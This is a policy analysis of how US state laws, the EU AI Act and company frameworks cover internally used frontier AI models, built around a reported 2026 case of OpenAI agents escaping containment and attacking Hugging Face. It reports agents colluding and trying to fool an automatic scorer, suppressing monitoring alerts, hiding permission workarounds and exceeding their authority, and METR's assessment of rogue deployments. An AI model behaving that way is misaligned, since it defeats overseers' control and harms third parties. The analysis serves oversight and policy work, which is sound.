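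Some officials have described these models inaccurately. OpenAI says it did not release an experimental model in July, but a coalition of 15 states appears to believe that it "released" one, judging by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Would a voluntary programme have called for a test?

No voluntary government programme in place in July 2026 gave outsiders an occasion to test this model. OpenAI was not planning a launch that would have prompted it to approach the UK AI Security Institute, and NIST has published nothing to show that CAISI's agreements required OpenAI to offer the model for testing.

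Trump's June order came closer to applying, because this model would probably have met its cyber-capability threshold. But the order's framework was not due until 1 August, and the period of government access would never have begun without a planned release. The White House accord came two months after the break-in.

OpenAI was itself testing the model when the agents escaped. Government testers who received the same model without safeguards would also have had to contain it, and the UK institute's accident, disclosed in August, suggests that they might have failed.

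### Did Article 55 of the EU AI Act require a report?

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Article 55's duty to report serious incidents begins when a developer places a model on the market, so it may not cover the prototype. OpenAI has good arguments for the same conclusion. If the few staff who used the prototype were all in California, and nobody used its output in the EU, the Act would not apply even on the wide reading. If some of them worked in Dublin, OpenAI could still rely on the exemption for testing in Article 2(8), because it never meant this evaluation to run in real-world conditions.

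The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol makes the case for a report much stronger. On the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle, the version with reduced safeguards would count as the same model as the one on sale. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, the model's part in the break-in could have been enough to require a report, which supports Bastians and Herbosch's view that the incident was reportable. The duty to report would have been much more doubtful if the prototype had acted without a commercial model.

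OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 25 July. The company informed the AI Office of the incident, but it is unclear whether this was a formal report under Article 55. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for missing the deadline, because the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun.

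### Did California's incident rules apply?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. LawAI, which analyses AI law, considers it "far from clear" whether the hack had to be reported under SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

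The obstacle to requiring a report seems to have been California's definition of a critical safety incident, rather than the prototype's internal status. Under the state's law, a developer can break into another company and still owe the state no report. The incident reporting form must ask whether an incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model", according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, so legislators expected some incidents to come from models that no customer had used.

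There is no public sign that OpenAI filed one. Mission Local notes that the details came instead from OpenAI's publications and outside investigators. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and OpenAI agreed to one on limited terms. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, even though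 agents had written in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

The investigators also disagree with OpenAI about the agents' goal. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the warning signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators examined the agents' behaviour, so their findings explain little about why staff let the June run continue.

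The volume of material also limited the analysis. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although it thought the agents were often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they mark in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly because they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Even so, OpenAI let them come back twice after they raised questions about the data, and it shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The public knows far more about the agents' conduct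 than it would from OpenAI's account alone.

### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general used general powers that apply whether or not a model has been released. The coalition of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena some weeks later, according to The Next Web. California also sent subpoenas, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, was dissatisfied with the replies, which he described as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

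California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. On the first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provisions of its Civil Code, but not SB 53.

The first claim concerns OpenAI's business conduct, including its public statements about safety. Bonta alleges that the company promised secure test environments and constant oversight while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Neither claim depends much on whether OpenAI ever planned to sell the model.

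Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of it for weeks. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. No court has ruled on these allegations.

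The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. It also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from those practices and repay money that people and organisations lost. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

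A suit of this kind can cover a model used only internally, but only after something has gone wrong. The suit gave California no access to the model before the attack, and four months later the state was still arguing with OpenAI over documents.

### A gap in scope or a failure of security

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had called for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Such proposals treat the break-in as evidence of a gap in what existing programmes cover, and the facts partly support this. No outside body had occasion to ask about the prototype, and no programme clearly required OpenAI to report the signs of trouble that built up over the six weeks before the intrusion.

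Others can reasonably see the break-in as a failure of security and monitoring. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in May and received an alert in June. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. A duty to test the prototype would have added little, because OpenAI was already testing it. Release-based rules cover GPT-5.6 Sol, but they did not stop its agents from taking part.

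OpenAI's claim about its monitoring calls for some caution, because it is the company's own account, given after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June staff identified the right evaluation but let it run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls will be enough by themselves. One possible reason is that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting around the limits of a task, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

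A scope rule that would have helped is also hard to write, because the first signs came during training and the attack came during an evaluation. Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment covers neither stage, since it excludes systems still under development. Even if OpenAI had fully complied with a duty to test models before staff use them, the agents could still have escaped.

A duty to contain models during training and report near misses would have had a better chance. A regulator who heard in May that agents had reached the internet might have asked what else they could reach. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the incident as a near miss. One of its teams noticed the agents' message board in May, yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know it existed or understand why it mattered.

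The security failure therefore explains the break-in better than the gap in scope does. The two are connected, though, because OpenAI's own safeguards were also weaker for internal use. It had monitored agents' reasoning mainly when staff used models for coding, and less in research. In experiments after the incident, the standing instructions and software from its customer products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A law could require similar controls for research models, although developers would have to leave out some of those controls when testing a model's full capabilities.

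## State laws that name internal use

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that explicitly mention the internal use of frontier models. All three require large developers to manage the risks of models used only by their staff and to report on those risks to the state, even if they never plan to release the models. None of the laws gives the state a right to test these models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

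New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the resulting amendment added California's requirement for regular summaries of internal-use risk. Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026, the law firm Latham & Watkins reports.

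### Which companies and models the laws cover

The three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That total includes later fine-tuning, and the threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers.

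Suppose a large developer trained Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, with 2 × 10^26 operations, and only staff in California use it. The EU AI Act almost certainly does not apply, but SB 53 does. With 5 × 10^25 operations instead, Heron would not count as a frontier model in California, but the EU would presume it posed systemic risk if the company marketed it there.

The revenue threshold could let a well-funded company escape these duties if it trains a frontier model and keeps it for its own research, because such a company may sell very little. Legislators first set the threshold at $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*. They later raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford to spend on compliance, but it doesn't reliably indicate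 how dangerous an unsold model is.

### Public reports depend on release

SB 53 defines "deploying" a frontier model as letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, so a company can send a model to METR or the UK institute for evaluation without deploying it. Releasing a model only to partners does count if they receive it for their own work.

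A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that never deploys a model does not have to publish this report.

The duty to manage risk is broader. AGORA's text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

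- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A model could do any of these before its release, so large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

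### What companies must do about internal use

A company must describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or its own people.

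California does not set a standard for any of this. A company could comply by describing a brief review by one manager and then carrying it out. It must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

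Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The word "any" may mean that a company that made no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarise. A company may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office, whereas in New York and Illinois the regulator must approve the change.

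The summaries are confidential in all three states. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the state's regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, to share them with other government bodies, so the office could warn federal testers at CAISI about a worrying internal model. California's law expressly allows officials to forward incident and whistleblower reports, but it does not mention forwarding the summaries.

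SB 53 also protects some of the employees most likely to notice a problem. The act, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, bars a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

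SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary researcher who sees an agent bypass its monitoring may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that researcher for reporting a breach of SB 53, but it may not protect them for reporting a danger that involves no legal violation.

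### When a company must report an incident

All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents, including those that involve internal use, but they define these incidents narrowly. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

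This helps explain why a California official said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage approaching $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out. The break-in began in a test, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking skills, so the exception might not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that their behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

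An earlier version of SB 53 would probably have covered the break-in. Bennett's analysis shows that in July 2025 the bill covered any loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property". Legislators then limited some categories to incidents that cause the more serious harms now in the law. They did this to address opponents' concerns, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*.

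California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident to report it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by waiting for a full investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If the incident had qualified, the deadline would have been 4 August in California and 23 July under a 72-hour rule. In all three states, a company has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

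### What New York and Illinois add

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| First report of an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
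| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

From January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The requirement applies whether or not the model is released, so a large developer that builds one in New York only for its own staff must still file. Illinois has adopted a similar rule. Both states will publish lists of the companies that have filed and can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file.

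Registration shows the regulator which companies to question. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but, as Kwon and Casper note about New York, not which systems the company uses internally or how capable they are.

New York's law also has a geographical limit that could exclude many internal-only models. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A company that sells a chatbot to New Yorkers has to comply for that model, but it may have no obligations for a stronger model that it developed and uses only in San Francisco. If staff in a Manhattan office connect to the stronger model remotely, the regulator could argue that it is operating partly in New York. Illinois set a similar limit for registration but not for the other requirements in its law.

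Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes this requirement as one that goes beyond California's law.

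The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor receives all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company must publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state.

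These audits could be a check on internal use. An auditor could compare the summaries a company sent to the state with the assessments behind them, and ask why nobody reviewed a model before hundreds of staff began using it. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor does not have to test the model.

### How much the laws leave to companies

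None of the three laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper, who wrote before Illinois passed its law, suggest that the word could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, how closely it is connected to other systems, or how far the company relies on its results. OpenAI's research agents now do more work than its human researchers, so its overall use is extensive under any interpretation. But a review is most useful earlier, while a new model still has few users. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI could have argued that its use was not yet extensive.

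The vagueness of "extensively" has a limited effect, because the word appears only in the part of the framework about reviews. The parts about managing risk from internal use, and the duty to send summaries, apply regardless of how many people use the model. A precise definition would also have drawbacks. For example, a limit based on the number of users would exclude a model that a single employee uses to direct thousands of agents.

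New York's regulator can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, so it could probably define "extensively". California gave no agency express power to do this. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but "extensively" is not on that list.

Companies also decide which changes to a model are important. A framework must explain when the company considers a model "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Those disclosures are the public reports that accompany a release, so for a model that stays inside the company, no particular change requires a new assessment. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and adds tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, although the company considered each change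 too small to disclose. The next quarterly summary may describe the new version, but staff will already have been using it for weeks.

Officials will struggle to check even an accurate summary, because companies do not have to send the test results or explain their methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group opposed copying the law nationally, so it had reason to emphasise the flaws, but the law's text largely supports its point. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company or demand the evidence behind a summary.

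The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage a company from hiding a bad result. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that sincerely underestimates its model's risk is therefore unlikely to face a penalty, even though its mistake may be as dangerous as a lie.

### Why California settled for summaries

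California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required safety protocols before training began and prohibited developers from "releasing or using" models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The ban on "using" such models would have restricted internal deployment directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

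SB 53 was meant to be lighter, and legislators weakened it further. The July 2025 version required companies to publish their assessments of internal-use risk and to undergo annual audits starting in 2030. Bennett explains that the late start would have given the new AI auditing industry time to grow. By September, legislators had dropped the audits, made the internal-use assessments confidential and asked only for summaries of them. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed protection for contractors who report dangers.

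The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these changes to "opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it.

There are good reasons to keep the assessments confidential. The legislature found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A detailed account of an unreleased model's hacking skills would also show thieves which weights were worth stealing. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate trade secrets, since their models and testing methods come from expensive research.

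These reasons only partly explain why California asks for summaries alone. The July version already let companies remove trade secrets and security details before publication. Once the documents were to be confidential, the state could have asked for the full assessments with less risk of a leak to rivals. But it would have needed secure storage and staff who could interpret the results. Summaries cost the state much less to handle, but officials learn less from them.

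### SB 53's first year

The public has little official evidence of how SB 53 is working. Companies should have been sending summaries throughout 2026, but outsiders cannot read them or easily find out whether every company has sent one. There has been no public enforcement action under SB 53 over the Hugging Face break-in, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

The frameworks are public, so they are easier to judge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which predates SB 53, required safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capabilities. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and to follow that explanation. The law can therefore prevent a company from quietly abandoning a commitment about internal use, but it does not require strict commitments, and it allows a threshold as high as OpenAI's.

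On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long study of how to implement SB 53. It has 13 authors, and Scott Singer was the lead writer. One author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which runs the reporting system, and another has joined Anthropic. The title describes the approach they see in the law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check what the companies say.

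Ziosi and her co-authors call the law a "critical first step" that should produce evidence for later policies. They find that risks that were hypothetical before it passed have now been documented, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. They also say California still has to settle basic questions, such as which companies to cover and how detailed the frameworks should be.

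They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also say the state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would happen through internal use. The first two recommendations suggest that California has limited means to check what companies tell it, and it currently relies on their confidential summaries for information about internal use.

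The first official figures are due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must then report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general on the whistleblower reports, both without naming companies. Neither has to publish anything about the internal-use summaries.

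## Company safety policies and METR's review of internal models

State laws let developers decide most of what their safety frameworks contain, so the companies' own policies determine what has to happen before staff start using a new model. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of its riskiest internal models, but can do so after staff start using them. OpenAI describes a safety review that happens before staff use a model. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta let METR examine their most capable internal models.

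### Anthropic's rules for internal models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model, as well as any internal model that Anthropic has determined poses significantly greater risks from "high-stakes misalignment or automated R&D" than the models in earlier reports. High-stakes misalignment means that a model with access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

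At a minimum, Anthropic must include in its reports any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If between reports it identifies a model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish a separate analysis.

Neither duty depends on release, so Anthropic may have to discuss a model in a public document even if it never releases the model. But Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies, and the 30 days start from that decision, no matter how long staff have already been using the model. The triggers for internal models also leave out weapons and hacking. If a new internal model were much better at designing pathogens but no more dangerous as a researcher or saboteur, the policy would not require Anthropic to publish anything about it.

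The policy sets no particular test that a model must pass before staff use it. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, and each Risk Report must discuss whether decisions made since the last report to use such models internally still look reasonable. That requirement gives staff a reason to decide carefully, but the public discussion comes months after the decisions.

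Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research. It is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If more computing power and better algorithms together used to produce a ninefold gain each year, they would have to produce an 81-fold gain.

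For models beyond this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing an internal model. That would address Apollo Research's scenario of a small group seizing power. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a company that paused alone might leave less careful rivals in the lead.

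Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of the report and lets at least 200 employees read the full one.

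### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In OpenAI's November 2026 account, the check comes earlier, in the safety review before ordinary staff use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covered agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. It set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for AI self-improvement, with fully automated AI research at the "Critical" level. OpenAI's leadership made the decisions on the advice of an internal safety group. The company promised to publish its findings for major deployments, which leaves it free to say little about a model that only its staff use.

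In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover some internal use. The company would review a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before large-scale internal deployment of a model that had reached an advanced threshold for automated AI research. Small internal trials and models below the threshold did not need a safety case.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 addressed internal use the least. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and had no threshold for automated AI research. Meta would not release a model that it rated "high" risk, but a core research team could keep working with it. Meta would stop development only if it rated the model's risk "critical".

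These policies differ most in timing. A review before staff use can keep a dangerous model away from the company's code and internal systems, whereas a report published afterwards mainly helps outsiders judge the company. None of the four requires an outsider's approval for internal use.

### How Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further than its policy required with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it later gave to its Project Glasswing partners. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company saw signs early in training that the model would be very capable, so it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, the first time it had done so. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's infrastructure.

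According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card's chapter on alignment, staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel while Anthropic kept the model out of its agent tools. The teams found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own that conflicted with Anthropic's. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made an early version available to staff.

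The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic saw only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company had been most concerned about long tasks in which the model works across a network, and these were hard to reproduce in a test.

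The system card reports rare cases of Anthropic's models taking actions that were clearly forbidden, and even rarer cases where they seemed to hide what they had done. In one case study, the model covered up how it had worked around its permissions. Anthropic also found mistakes late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

IST notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic considers the final model "greatly improved". This means that Anthropic's staff used less reliable versions than the outside partners, who received the final model, and used them on systems that mattered to the company.

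A day is far less time than the UK institute's standard test takes or the EU's Code of Practice suggests for such a review. A longer review might have found more, but some problems may appear only when a model does real work for hours at a time. That is a reason for a company to give a new model to a few staff at first, with limited permissions, and to widen access as it learns how the model behaves.

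### When the public learned about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published its system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. That gap was much shorter than GPT-4's six months, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, uses Mythos Preview as an example of how internal use can create risks before rules for external deployment address them.

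Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February, the same day staff got Mythos Preview. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes the policy's rule that Risk Reports would cover internal models if Anthropic determined that they "could pose significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. The most capable model in the Risk Report that preceded the April system card was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later judged that the risk from misalignment was very low for Mythos Preview but higher than for earlier models. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic should have said something in February, because they cannot check what it had concluded by then.

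The current 30-day rule might not have led to an earlier announcement. If Anthropic had decided on the first day of internal use that the model's risks were significantly greater, it would have had to publish an analysis by 26 March. If it had decided this two weeks later, an announcement on 7 April would have been on time.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold for automated AI research, though "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed the gains to factors other than AI doing the research. It based its overall judgement of the model's risks partly on noisy trends and staff reports, because the model had reached the top of many of the company's more objective tests.

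Anthropic also explains that its policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release. The company withheld it largely because of the model's hacking skills, which the policy's thresholds do not cover. The decision was cautious, but much depended on Anthropic's judgement outside its written rules.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on unreleased models and on a review process before internal deployment, so such reviews seem to have become a regular part of the company's work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training new models or giving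 them to its staff, so the gap between internal and public models could widen, and internal reviews may soon matter more.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the risk that AI agents inside four companies might escape their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, describes the project as a pilot and says the firm helped negotiate the agreements.

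The exercise took place in February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), its researchers had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models. The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved. One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems.

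The researchers asked what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards. They measured capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. They then compared the results with what the companies reported about agents' everyday work.

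The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power.

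METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

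The finding about hard tasks soon proved relevant, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on a very hard test. METR's review could not have prevented the break-in, since it described the companies' models and safeguards in February and March. It also covered only loss of control, not how well the companies guarded against theft or misuse by their own employees.

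Still, METR's design suits internal-only models better than tests tied to release do. METR examined each company as a whole at a particular time, including models with no launch date, and it argues that companies could repeat the review periodically. A company could not avoid the review by delaying a launch, although it could decline to take part.

### METR's return to Anthropic

METR returned to Anthropic between August and October to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also reviewed staff surveys, figures on hiring and computing power, and performance data for released and unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

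The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier research.

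The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research involves a doubling in the pace of progress, which is well above 1.4 and well below 2.9. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

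Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that the company considers past the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits information important for judging the risk. Whether a review is compulsory therefore depends partly on Anthropic's own judgement of its model. The company can also invite reviewers before it is required to, as it did here.

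Readers cannot easily decide whether METR or Anthropic is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence it had to leave out. Even without the redactions, people could have disagreed, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

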